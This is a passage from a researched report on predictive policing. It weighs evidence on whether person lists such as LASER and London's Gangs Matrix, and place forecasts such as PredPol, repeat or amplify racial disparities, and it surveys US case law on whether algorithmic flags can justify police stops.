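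Often the points did not determine who was listed either. Of the eight areas the auditors visited, five took names from officers' informal referrals and two did not use the points. The database included 112 people with zero points. Among people with a detailed breakdown, 44% had at most one recorded arrest for violence and about half had none involving a gun.

| | Active list, August 2018 | Arrests for violent crime, 2012–2018 |
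|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 53% | 49% |
| Black | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |

The racial make-up of the list was close to that of arrests for violent crime, which is unsurprising because analysts looked for candidates in arrest reports and interview cards. Members of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, argued that gang and parole records act as proxies for race, according to KFI AM 640's *LAPD Chief to Outline New Data Policies* (2019). The list's similarity to arrests does not refute their argument, because arrests are as weak a benchmark here as they were for New York's stops.

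The evidence that LASER reduced violence comes from the Newton pilot, where murders fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Violent crime fell significantly there but not in the 18 areas used for comparison. The company that reported these results had helped design the programme. Extra patrols also started at the same time as the list, so the fall can't be credited to the list alone.

The department suspended the list in August 2018 after criticism at a public meeting. In April 2019, after the audit, police chief Michel Moore announced that he would scrap it (Police Magazine, 2019).

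### London's Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, set up its Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots. To add someone, officers needed reliable intelligence from more than one source that the person belonged to a gang. The force then scored people on evidence of violence and weapons offences, and on intelligence that they had access to weapons or were involved in gang violence or at risk from it. The score put each person in a red, amber or green category. People on the Matrix could expect what StopWatch, a group that campaigns for fair policing, calls "an enhanced level of policing".

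Chicago's later scores covered everyone with a recent arrest, but the Matrix covered only people the police believed were in gangs. Two inquiries in 2018 found problems with that judgement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, accepted that the database had a valid purpose but ruled that the police had run it unlawfully, according to SCL's *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018). The 32 London boroughs each kept their own list and applied the rules inconsistently.

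The second inquiry, by the mayor's policing office, examined more than 7,000 people who had been on the Matrix. OnLondon's *Metropolitan Police recommended to ‘comprehensively overhaul’ its Gangs Matrix database* quotes the inquiry's finding that the number of young black men on the Matrix was "disproportionate to their likelihood of criminality and victimisation". When the office repeated the comparison in October 2022, young black men were still over-represented, and the Metropolitan Police concedes that ethnicity could not be ruled out as a cause.

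The evidence that a list amplified a disparity is strongest for the Matrix, which was more unequal than the police's own records of offenders and victims. A likely reason is that officers decided who belonged to a gang. The lists in Chicago and Los Angeles were about as unequal as the arrests they drew on.

The police argued that the Matrix worked. The 7,000 people received increasing numbers of convictions, cautions and warnings before the police added them to the Matrix, far fewer while they were on it, and fewer still after they left. The 2018 review accepted that the Matrix had a positive effect. But police add people when their offending is at its worst, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, as with crime in New York's impact zones. The Chicago study, which used a comparison group to account for this, found no benefit to the people listed.

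In February 2020, the Mayor of London's *Mayor’s intervention results in overhaul of Met's Gangs Matrix* reported that the police had taken nearly 490 people with little or no evidence linking them to gangs off the Matrix. Two years later, the human rights group Liberty sued on behalf of the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK. Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* reports that the police removed more than 1,100 people before the case reached court. In Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024), the claimants say the force also conceded that the Matrix was unlawful. The Matrix closed on February 13, 2024.

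### The replacement in London

The police now use a Violence Harm Assessment, which does not require gang membership. It scores people mainly on reports of knife crime, gun crime, aggravated burglary and homicide, weighted by harm, and can also include intelligence. The score for each crime report falls by a third every 12 months. If each reduction applies to the remaining score, an offence worth 90 points counts for 60 after one year, 40 after two and about 27 after three.

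On paper, this method leaves officers less discretion than the Matrix did. Stops are not among the published inputs, so the loop in the Los Angeles example could operate only indirectly, for instance if a stop produced intelligence. The Metropolitan Police says the assessment may be the reason for policing action but is not itself policing action.

In March 2024, 942 of the 1,413 people on the new list (67%) were black, the Metropolitan Police said in reply to an information request. Its *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026) count 1,632 people on July 3, 2026. Officers had recorded 62% of them as black, but only 45% described themselves that way. Another 11% called themselves mixed and 15% gave no answer. The 2024 figures probably also use officers' descriptions, in which case the black share has fallen slightly.

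Between March and July 2026 the police added 770 people to the list and removed 710, nearly half of those listed in March. More than a quarter of the people on the current list are under 18.

Ffrench, who founded UNJUST UK, and Whitfield call the assessment more systematic than the Matrix but still racially discriminatory, because the police have not explained why so many of the people on it are black. The share of black people on it does not by itself show whether the assessment is discriminatory, since the published figures do not compare that share with the racial mix of people suspected of the same offences. That comparison revealed the racial disparity in the Matrix, although suspects recorded by police are an imperfect benchmark.

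### Is violence concentrated enough to justify a list?

Police justify these lists by arguing that a small number of people are involved in much of the serious violence, so focusing on them could prevent a lot of harm. The Mayor of London notes that gang violence is a small share of all violence in the city but a significant share of the most serious violence.

In the year after Chicago's list came out, 0.7% of the people on it were murdered. Among people who had been arrested but weren't on the list, the rate was 0.4% for those with a link to a murder victim and 0.03% for those without one. Saunders and colleagues say that people on the list were 233 times as likely to be murdered as the average resident, but they seem to have used the rate for people without a criminal record. Chicago had 405 murders among about 2.7 million people, so the ratio to the average resident is closer to 47.

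Even so, only three of the 405 victims were on the list, and more than 99% of the 426 people listed were not murdered that year. If police had listed everyone with a link to an earlier victim, the list would have had about 18,000 names and included 67 of the victims, or 17%. The other victims had no such link, and 85 had no criminal record.

Later versions may have done better. The model's developers reported that 29% of the 400 highest-scoring people were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which would be a high hit rate for such a rare event. But the figure is the developers' own, and if "involved" includes people arrested for shootings, police attention to the list could have raised it.

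Better predictions help only if police know how to act on them. Saunders and colleagues cite a review that found promising results from focused deterrence, in which police and community groups warn a small group of offenders and offer them help. Organisers chose the participants using local knowledge, not a predictive score. Most of the studies measured crime across the area rather than among participants. The evidence therefore gives some support to working with small high-risk groups, but little to using a score to choose whom officers approach.

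The harm from a false flag also depends on the response. An offer of a job or counselling does little harm, repeated stops do more, and a heavier criminal charge does more still.

### Person-based tools in 2025 and 2026

Police forces still score people. In February 2025 Amnesty International UK reported that 11 British forces had used tools to predict or profile individuals, and 32 had used tools for places. These counts include past use, so fewer forces may use the tools now.

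London's police also rank the men they consider most dangerous to women, under a project called V100. The Metropolitan Police's *Equality Impact Assessment* describes it as a data-led way to find the most harmful perpetrators of violence against women and girls. Like the Violence Harm Assessment, V100 ranks people by harm, but it covers offences that mostly take place in private and that victims often don't report. These records may therefore depend less on street patrols and more on who reports to the police.

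Campaigners want Britain to ban such tools, and MPs have proposed a ban, according to Computer Weekly. The European Union already bans predictions of individual offending based solely on profiling.

The law professor Elizabeth Joh told a workshop that police use of predictive technology is growing in the United States. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) summarises her concern about a "handoff problem", in which software produces a prediction but nobody has settled what the officer who receives it should do. Chicago's commanders faced this problem in 2013, and most of them decided to increase contact with the people listed.

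## Do crime forecasts for places repeat or amplify past policing?

A place-based forecast flags streets rather than people, unlike Chicago's list or London's Matrix, but it can still affect who is stopped because officers can only stop people where they patrol. If software sends extra patrols to black neighbourhoods without good reason, officers will stop more black people even if each officer treats everyone alike. New York's commanders chose their impact zones by hand, while PredPol, a program that professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, released in 2011, uses a formula to choose places.

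### How PredPol scores a map square

PredPol borrows its mathematics from models of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that a burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected rate of crime in square n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime recorded in the square, at time tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω sets how fast the boost fades.

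Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, so each recorded crime adds 0.02 to the daily rate at first and half as much after a week. Square X has a background rate of 0.02, or about seven crimes a year, and no recent crime. Square Y has a background rate of only 0.01, but a resident reported a burglary there two days ago. Its rate is now 0.01 + 0.02 × e^(−0.2), or 0.026, which puts it above X for another five days. (The values are invented.)

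The program re-estimates the background rates every day from the previous 365 days of records, weighting each crime by the probability that it was not an aftershock. If a second burglary happened in Y today, that probability would be 0.01 ÷ 0.026, or 38%, so Y's background total for the year would rise by 0.38 of a crime. A recorded crime therefore raises a square's score a lot for about a week and a little for a year.

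In the version that Mohler and colleagues tested, the squares were 150 metres across, and officers received a map of the 20 highest-scoring squares in their division for each shift. The formula uses no information about race or about crimes that nobody recorded.

### A feedback loop in an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who patrols two areas. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

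Suppose the two areas have equal crime, but past policing has left 60 records in A and 40 in B. The officer goes to A 60% of the time, so on average 60% of new records come from A and the split stays at 60–40. The urn model never corrects the old disparity because the officer learns nothing about one area while patrolling the other.

Single runs drift away from the average. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share is a random draw from a Beta(60, 40) distribution, so about 95% of runs end between 50% and 70%. With only 6 and 4 records at the start, early luck can decide the result. The average is still 60%, but the runs spread much more widely, and B ends up with more patrols than A in about one in four.

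The outcome changes if one area yields even slightly more crime per visit. If a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52% of them, but B's share heads towards 100%, whatever the records were at the start. Each visit to B adds slightly more to the records on average than a visit to A, the extra records bring more visits to B, and nothing in the process offsets this.

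That proof describes where the process ends, but with a gap this small, getting there takes a long time. Starting from 50 records each and ignoring chance, it would take about 67,000 patrol visits for B to reach a 60% share, or nine years at 20 visits a day. A wider gap would speed this up, as would discarding old records. The gap can also arise without any difference in crime. If officers recorded drug use in one area and overlooked it in the other, the same process would start even if residents of both areas used drugs equally.

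Ensign and colleagues propose a correction. After the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball, and they add the new record only if its colour differs from the first ball's. Suppose A gets 90% of the patrols and the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either area. In 1,000 days the officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps about a tenth of A's records and nine-tenths of B's, leaving about 9 from each.

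### Crimes that police find and crimes that victims report

Everything so far assumes that all records come from patrols. When a victim calls the police, the record doesn't depend on where officers were that day. If x is A's share of patrols and λ is an area's true crime rate, then

new records in A = (w_d × x × λ_A) + (w_r × λ_A)

where w_d and w_r are the weights of discovered and reported crimes. The share x settles where it equals A's share of all new records.

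Ensign and colleagues applied this to estimated drug crime in two parts of Oakland, California, with 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The busier area should get 56.7% of the patrols. The other shares in this table come from their model.

| Where the records come from | Long-run patrol share of the busier area |
|---|---|
| Police discoveries only | 100% |
| Discoveries and reports, equally weighted | 60% |
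| Reports, with about 6% from discoveries | 57% |

The last row may be closest to ordinary crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers on the scene report about 6%. At that level the feedback loop has little effect. For drug possession, which rarely has a victim to call the police, officers probably supply most of the records.

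The correction worked in simulations of both the urn and PredPol's own formula, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy. But the correction relies on the assumption that discoveries and reports follow the true crime rate in each area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is doubtful and that the correction might fail if it doesn't hold.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known evidence that forecasts repeat past policing is a simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?* No complete record of crime exists to compare with police records, so they studied drug use, an offence that health surveys also measure. They estimated the number of drug users in each map square of Oakland by combining a 2011 national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents with the city's demographic make-up.

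Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white and low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, as in the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have directed extra patrols at black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, and at people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in every group. The formula flagged squares that were already over-represented in the records, so this part of the study shows forecasts repeating past policing.

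The simulation tested for amplification by assuming that police would find 20% more crime wherever PredPol sent them, and adding those crimes to the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation can't show how strong this feedback loop would be in Oakland.

Lum answered common objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Some critics said that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland data included drug incidents that had not led to an arrest. Others pointed out that the survey estimates place drug use at people's homes, but people don't always take drugs there. Lum cited research finding that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events, and noted that about 65% of the recorded incidents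 were for possession rather than dealing.

The third objection was that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum said they had picked drugs because independent data existed, and that the argument applied to any biased records. This is a fair defence of the finding that forecasts repeat past policing, but a weaker one for amplification, because the feedback loop depends on the share of records that come from patrols, which is probably small for burglary.

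### What PredPol actually predicted

PredPol did not release its predictions, but journalists at Gizmodo found millions of them on an unprotected server. In 2021 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, analysed 5.9 million predictions made for 38 American cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021. It compared the number of predictions with the population of each census block group.

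| | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share of residents in the most-targeted 5% of block groups, compared with the whole jurisdiction | 28% higher | 16% higher | 17% lower |
| Jurisdictions where most of the group lived in block groups targeted less than the median | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| Median correlation between predictions and the group's share of residents | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.26 |

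The pattern is widespread, but the correlations are weak. In ten jurisdictions the usual trends by race or income did not appear, in some cases because the predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks or main roads in affluent white areas. Block groups are also much larger than PredPol's squares. The Markup found that in 89 of 135 block groups with fairly stable populations, the targeted blocks had an even higher share of black and Latino residents than the block group as a whole.

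PredPol predicted crimes in some places almost all the time. It predicted 3,276 assaults in 614 days at the Sweet Union Apartments, a public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas. Police made 31 arrests there in that period, four of them for assault or domestic violence. The company said Jacksonville had set up too many shifts, which duplicated predictions.

Resident population is a poor benchmark for patrols, as it is for stops, because crime is not spread evenly. The Markup had no independent measure of crime, so it compared the predictions with arrests. In all 11 departments that supplied detailed arrest data, the most-targeted block groups also had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. The forecasts therefore resembled existing policing, though differences in crime could explain some of the resemblance.

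These data can't show whether the forecasts changed policing. The Markup found no strong link between predictions and arrests, and nearly every department refused to say how officers had responded. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to fewer than 2% of predictions, according to records that may be incomplete. The Los Angeles police inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations. Forecasts can't start a feedback loop if officers ignore them. Departments without good patrol logs also could not apply the correction that Ensign and colleagues propose, which depends on how often police visit each area.

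In 2023 the same newsroom checked 23,631 of the Plainfield predictions against crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched, a hit rate below 0.5%. Each prediction named a type of crime in one small square during one shift, so a low rate is unsurprising. An officer sent to a square would hardly ever have met the predicted crime, but the check does not show whether a human analyst would have done better.

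### The company's reply, and who reports crime

Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, told The Markup that some areas got more predictions because their residents reported more crime. He also said the company advises police not to include offences that depend on officers' discretion, such as drug crimes. Some departments included them anyway, and Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug predictions.

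For burglary and car theft, this reply addresses much of the worry about feedback loops. But the records are still inaccurate, because people in some areas call the police less often. The 2024 study of under-reporting gives the example of Kensington, where middle-class residents were more likely to report crimes and have the police accept their reports. Police there tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, and racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all.

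Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested how differences in crime reporting affect a forecast. According to the summary in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026), Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crimes across Bogotá, Colombia, to match each district's rate of victimisation, then removed the share that victims there would not report. Both a self-exciting model like PredPol's and a simple moving average placed fewer hot spots in low-reporting districts than the crime there justified.

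If two districts each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other, the first appears to have twice as many. This error can occur without a feedback loop or prejudice by officers. It may run opposite to the pattern in Oakland, because a minority neighbourhood that reports fewer burglaries out of distrust of the police could get too few patrols for burglary and too many for drugs.

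### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues ran the only randomised trial of PredPol's formula that looked at its effect on patrols, in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, the algorithm and a crime analyst each chose 20 map squares per shift, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The maps looked the same, so officers did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had chosen the squares. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

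Mohler and colleagues found that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts, in tests that included two police divisions in Kent, England. At average patrol times, crime in Los Angeles fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts'. Only the fall with the algorithm's maps was statistically significant, and the difference was too uncertain to show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did.

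Some of the same researchers later examined arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol. The table adds up the paper's counts for the three divisions, with one division's figures adjusted because it had fewer algorithm days.

| Arrests of black, Latino and white people | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
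|---|---|---|
| Whole divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black / Latino / white | 41% / 45% / 14% | 41% / 46% / 13% |
| Inside the chosen squares | 169 | 326 |
| Black / Latino / white | 49% / 40% / 12% | 56% / 34% / 10% |

On days when the algorithm chose the squares to patrol, the racial mix of arrests across whole divisions barely changed, but arrests inside the squares about doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this increase to the algorithm having found squares with more crime, and arrests per reported crime were indeed about the same or lower on those days.

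The racial mix of arrests inside the squares did not differ significantly either, but the numbers there are small. The black share was seven percentage points higher on algorithm days. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but so could a real effect. The trial is good evidence against a large shift in arrests across a division, but weak evidence about what happened inside the squares.

Brantingham and colleagues also note that they had no data on stops or searches that ended without an arrest. They think it unlikely that these rose while arrests stayed level. That is less reassuring given that New York police made hundreds of thousands of stops a year that led to no arrest.

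### The Baltimore simulations

Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with the method it was supposed to improve on, hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. They modeled hot-spot policing with kernel density estimation, which places a small hill on the map at each past crime and adds the hills together. One version used the last month of crimes and another about a year.

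The simulation replayed real crimes from Baltimore over 300 days from January 1, 2019. Each day, every method assigned officers to neighbourhoods. The chance that police detected a crime was

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − 0.5)^k

where k is the number of officers in the neighbourhood. One officer therefore detects half of the crimes and two detect 75%. Detected crimes entered the records for the next day's forecast. Semsar and colleagues ran eight settings, 20 times each, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without a 40% chance that someone reported each crime, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

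On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six, it had the smallest gap between black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. Its margins were modest in further runs with different reporting rates. It detected about 5% more crimes than the one-year map and 28% more than the one-month map, and its racial gap was 10% and 5% smaller, respectively.

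Its advantage shrank over time. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. The table shows the number of settings in which each kind of inequality grew during the simulation.

| Inequality that grew | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods, in police numbers or police per crime | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
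| Between black and white neighbourhoods, in police per crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Between black and white neighbourhoods, in average share of police | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplifies bias faster than hot-spot policing and could become worse in the long run. The evidence is better for neighbourhoods than for race. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew about twice as fast with PredPol as with the one-year map, and this held when they varied the reporting rate, but the results on how fast racial bias grew did not. The one-month map amplified bias about as fast as PredPol, so the difference between PredPol and the one-year map may come partly from how heavily each method relies on recent crimes.

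The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. PredPol shifted officers towards black neighbourhoods in most settings when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but towards white ones when it covered all crimes. With all crimes included, the places it over-policed most often included mostly white areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton, and white neighbourhoods had a larger share of the crime in the worst-affected areas. In some settings the racial gap narrowed, but only because police were moving away from neighbourhoods of the race that started with more officers, and the gap could later have reopened in the other direction.

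The simulated feedback loop is probably much stronger than a real one, because a single patrol officer does not detect half of all crimes in a neighbourhood. The simulation also left out any deterrent effect of patrols. It treated the police records as the complete list of crimes, so a method could score as fair by matching records that past policing had already distorted.

Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, simulated patrols in Baltimore and Chicago with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learns to produce examples resembling real ones. The network learned from crime locations and produced 60 patrol positions a month. Barman and Barman used each neighbourhood's racial mix to assign crimes to groups, then divided the share of black residents' crimes that patrols detected by the share for white residents.

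| City and year | Average detection ratio, black ÷ white |
|---|---|
| Baltimore 2017 | 0.95 |
| Baltimore 2018 | 0.08 |
| Baltimore 2019 | 15,714 |
| Chicago 2022 | 0.22 |

The figure for 2019 is so large because patrols detected almost no crimes assigned to white residents, so the ratio's denominator was close to zero. The gap in detection rates that year averaged 1.6 percentage points. Barman and Barman also report ratios of about 0.08 and 0.51 for the same city and year in other parts of the study, which would mean a bias in the opposite direction. The ratios are too unstable to be of much use as estimates of bias in either city.

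They describe the results as evidence of a runaway loop, but they retrained the network every month on that month's crime records, not on the crimes the patrols had detected. The simulation therefore tests whether patrols copy the pattern in the records and can't show amplification over time. When they replaced 30% of the 2019 training data with artificial crimes spread equally across racial groups, the ratio rose from 0.51 to 3.11, reversing the disparity instead of removing it.

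### Why the trial and the simulations can both be right

The Los Angeles trial used crimes that victims mostly report, while Lum and Isaac simulated drug crime. In the urn model, that difference alone replaces a runaway feedback loop with an error of less than one percentage point. Brantingham and colleagues also make this distinction and say there may be reason for pessimism if police feed arrests or discretionary offences into a forecast.

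The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. It alternated at random between the algorithm's and the analysts' maps from day to day, but both used the same police records. If patrols on algorithm days had added extra crimes to those records, the analysts would have seen them too, and any drift would have affected both sets of maps. Each division took part for only five to eight months.

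The studies also measured forecasts against different benchmarks. Lum and Isaac used an estimate of actual drug use. The trial used the choices of human analysts, who may have relied on the same skewed records. If the forecasts and the analysts were equally biased, the trial would show no difference. Its result means that the algorithm did not make arrests noticeably more unequal than they already were. Brantingham and colleagues state that they did not test whether the existing arrests were biased.

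Defenders of forecasting also dispute that extra patrols are harmful. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they ignored accurate forecasts for fear of bias. PredPol took a similar view of a 2018 study led by Mohler. According to The Markup, the study found that if Indianapolis had used PredPol, Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. Mohler's team found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said the company did not adopt it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates."

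Whether that is a good reason depends on what officers do when they arrive. A parked patrol car that deters burglars may well protect the people who live on that street, but the extra stops in New York's impact zones mostly produced no measurable reduction in crime.

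## When may police act on a computer's flag?

Police can use a forecast to decide which street to patrol, and an agent can use an outlier score to pick out a car, but neither gives them legal grounds to stop anyone. In the United States, an officer still needs reasonable suspicion or, for a driver, a traffic violation. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether a computer's output can count as reasonable suspicion, so lawyers argue from older cases in which officers relied on a profile, a neighbourhood or someone's appearance.

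### Profiles, neighbourhoods and ethnicity

In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), federal drug agents stopped Andrew Sokolow at Honolulu airport. He had paid $2,100 for two plane tickets from a roll of $20 bills and had spent only 48 hours in Miami, a source city for drugs, although the round trip took 20 hours. He had checked no luggage, seemed nervous and was travelling under a name that did not match his phone listing. The agents found more than a kilogram of cocaine in his bag.

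Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for seven justices, conceded that each fact was consistent with innocent travel but held that together they amounted to reasonable suspicion. He thought it made no difference that the facts also matched a government profile of drug couriers, because the agent had to state the facts and the court judged those. On this reasoning, "the software flagged him" would carry little weight, but the trips that led to the flag might. A two-day trip to a border town resembles Sokolow's two days in Miami, but Sokolow had also paid cash for his tickets and seemed to be travelling under a false name.

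Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that agents adapted the drug-courier profile to whomever they had stopped. In various earlier cases, they had called it suspicious to leave a plane first, last or in the middle. Software with fixed criteria would at least prevent that, if police recorded the criteria before the stop.

*Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) is a closer precedent for the forecasts in the last section. Sam Wardlow saw four police cars arrive in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing, and he ran. An officer caught him, patted him down and found a handgun. The court held, by five votes to four, that being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, but that officers may take it into account. It also held that running away without provocation in such an area was enough. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the four in the minority that innocent people there, especially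 members of minorities, may have reason to avoid the police.

If a court treated a PredPol square as a high-crime area, officers still could not stop everyone inside it, but they would need less evidence about each person than they would a few streets away. The square is an improvement on the borough that one New York officer counted as a crime pattern, because it is much smaller. But it is weak evidence about anyone standing in it, because fewer than 1 in 200 of the Plainfield predictions matched a reported crime.

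*United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975) is the case closest to the Border Patrol's plate-reader programme. Two agents in southern California pursued a car only because its three occupants looked Mexican. The court ruled the stop unconstitutional because stops on that basis would affect a great deal of lawful traffic. It listed facts that agents could use instead, such as the driver's behaviour, a heavily loaded vehicle and the usual patterns of traffic on the road. A departure from usual traffic can therefore contribute to suspicion.

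But the court did not exclude ethnicity. According to SCOTUSblog, a news site about the court, the justices were swayed by the government's claim that between 1 and 12 million unauthorised migrants lived in the country and that 85% of them were Mexican. Justice Lewis Powell concluded that the likelihood of a person of Mexican ancestry being a non-citizen was "high enough to make Mexican appearance a relevant factor".

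That sentence mattered again in July 2025, when a federal judge in Los Angeles temporarily barred immigration agents from stopping people solely because of any combination of their apparent race or ethnicity, their speaking Spanish or accented English, their presence at a place such as a car wash or bus stop, and the kind of work they did. On September 8, in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended that order while the appeal continued. The vote was apparently 6–3, according to Little's *"Roving patrols," reasonable suspicion, and Perdomo*. The majority gave no reasons.

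Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, argued that about 10% of people in the Los Angeles area were in the country illegally, and that they often gathered at certain places and did certain jobs. He said ethnicity alone could not justify a stop but could count alongside such facts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that nearly 47% of the area's residents are Hispanic or Latino, and that the four factors describe a very large group of presumably innocent people. The order applies only during the appeal, but it lets agents make stops that the trial judge had found probably unlawful.

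### Can software supply the suspicion?

*Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (Ferguson, 2012) points out that stops already rest on predictions, including informants' tips, courier profiles and high-crime areas. Ferguson, a law professor, expected courts to accept forecasts too, as a "plus factor" that adds to whatever the officer saw. In a reply, Arcila (2014) suggested that people might be better off overall if courts excluded predictive policing from the assessment of reasonable suspicion.

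Ferguson later became more worried about data on individuals. Ferguson (2015), in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion*, contrasts "small data" suspicion, in which an officer watches a stranger, with "big data" suspicion, in which the officer can look up who the person is. Detective McFadden knew nothing about the men on the corner in Cleveland except what he saw them do. An officer who can see a person's arrests, contacts and journeys on a screen may make fewer mistakes, but can nearly always find enough facts to justify a stop. Ferguson concludes that a rule meant to prevent unreasonable stops can become a way to justify them.

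*Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), by Michael Rich, another law professor, focuses on the software. Officers have long used machines such as radar guns to gather facts, but what Rich calls automated suspicion algorithms also infer from the facts that a particular person is probably committing a crime. He argues that this inference cannot by itself justify police action, because courts consider all the circumstances and a program uses only the data it has. For example, an algorithm might flag a trailer heading for the border without data showing that it is full of furniture, which an officer could see by looking inside. Rich also doubts that judges can test such programs properly, and wants their accuracy checked outside the courtroom.

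In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's alert can justify a search if the dog has performed well in training or certification. A dog cannot explain its alert, so by analogy police could rely on an unexplained flag after showing that the software had passed a good test. Customs and Border Protection has published no such test. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the court upheld a stop by a deputy who had looked up a truck's plate, learned that the owner's licence had been revoked and assumed that the owner was driving. That check linked the truck to a specific offence, whereas an outlier score shows only that a journey is rare.

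### Should reasonable suspicion have a number?

If software produces probabilities, courts could decide how high the probability must be before police may act. Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, argues that algorithms could judge suspicion far more accurately than officers do, so police would stop and search fewer innocent people. For this to work, he argues, the software must not rely on race or other improper factors, it must consider facts specific to the individual, and courts must put numbers on their standards.

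The Supreme Court has always refused to set a percentage for reasonable suspicion. It has said only that the standard is "considerably short" of more likely than not, which puts it well below 50%. When the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed federal judges in the early 1980s, they put it at roughly 30% on average. New York's stops for suspected weapons would fail a 30% standard, since their hit rate was about 3%.

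Goel and colleagues' 2017 article makes the more modest proposal of using a model's estimate of the chance of finding a weapon as evidence of whether an officer had reasonable suspicion. The estimate is based on the reasons for a stop listed on the department's own form, so a department that thinks the model misses something has an incentive to improve the form.

The Los Angeles case shows why a number alone would not work. On Kavanaugh's figures, about 2 million of the area's 20 million people are there illegally. With a threshold of 10%, agents could stop anyone at all. About 9.4 million residents are Hispanic or Latino, so if every person there illegally were Hispanic, which is not the case, the chance for a randomly chosen Hispanic resident would be 21%. That is higher than the hit rate of New York's stops in 2011, yet nearly four in five of the people stopped would be there lawfully,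 and the agents would know nothing about them except their ethnicity. (The 10% is the government's estimate, and Sotomayor notes that it came without a citation.)

A workable rule would need a second condition, that the probability be well above the base rate because of something the particular person did. A flag from an outlier detector can meet this condition and still fall short of the probability threshold. When 1 in 1,000 cars carries contraband, a flag can raise the chance almost eighteenfold and still leave it below 2%, which is lower than any threshold judges are likely to accept.

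### How a traffic violation hides the flag

Police rarely have to defend a flag in court, because of *Whren v. United States* (1996). Plainclothes officers in a part of Washington with a lot of drug dealing saw a truck wait more than 20 seconds at a stop sign. When they turned round to follow it, the driver turned without signalling and sped off. They stopped the truck and saw bags of crack cocaine in Michael Whren's hands. Whren and the driver, who were both black, argued that the traffic violation was an excuse for the stop. The department's own rules discouraged plainclothes officers from making such stops. The justices ruled unanimously that an officer's real motive does not matter under the Fourth Amendment if the driver broke a traffic law. Anyone who suspects racial targeting has to bring an equal protection claim instead.

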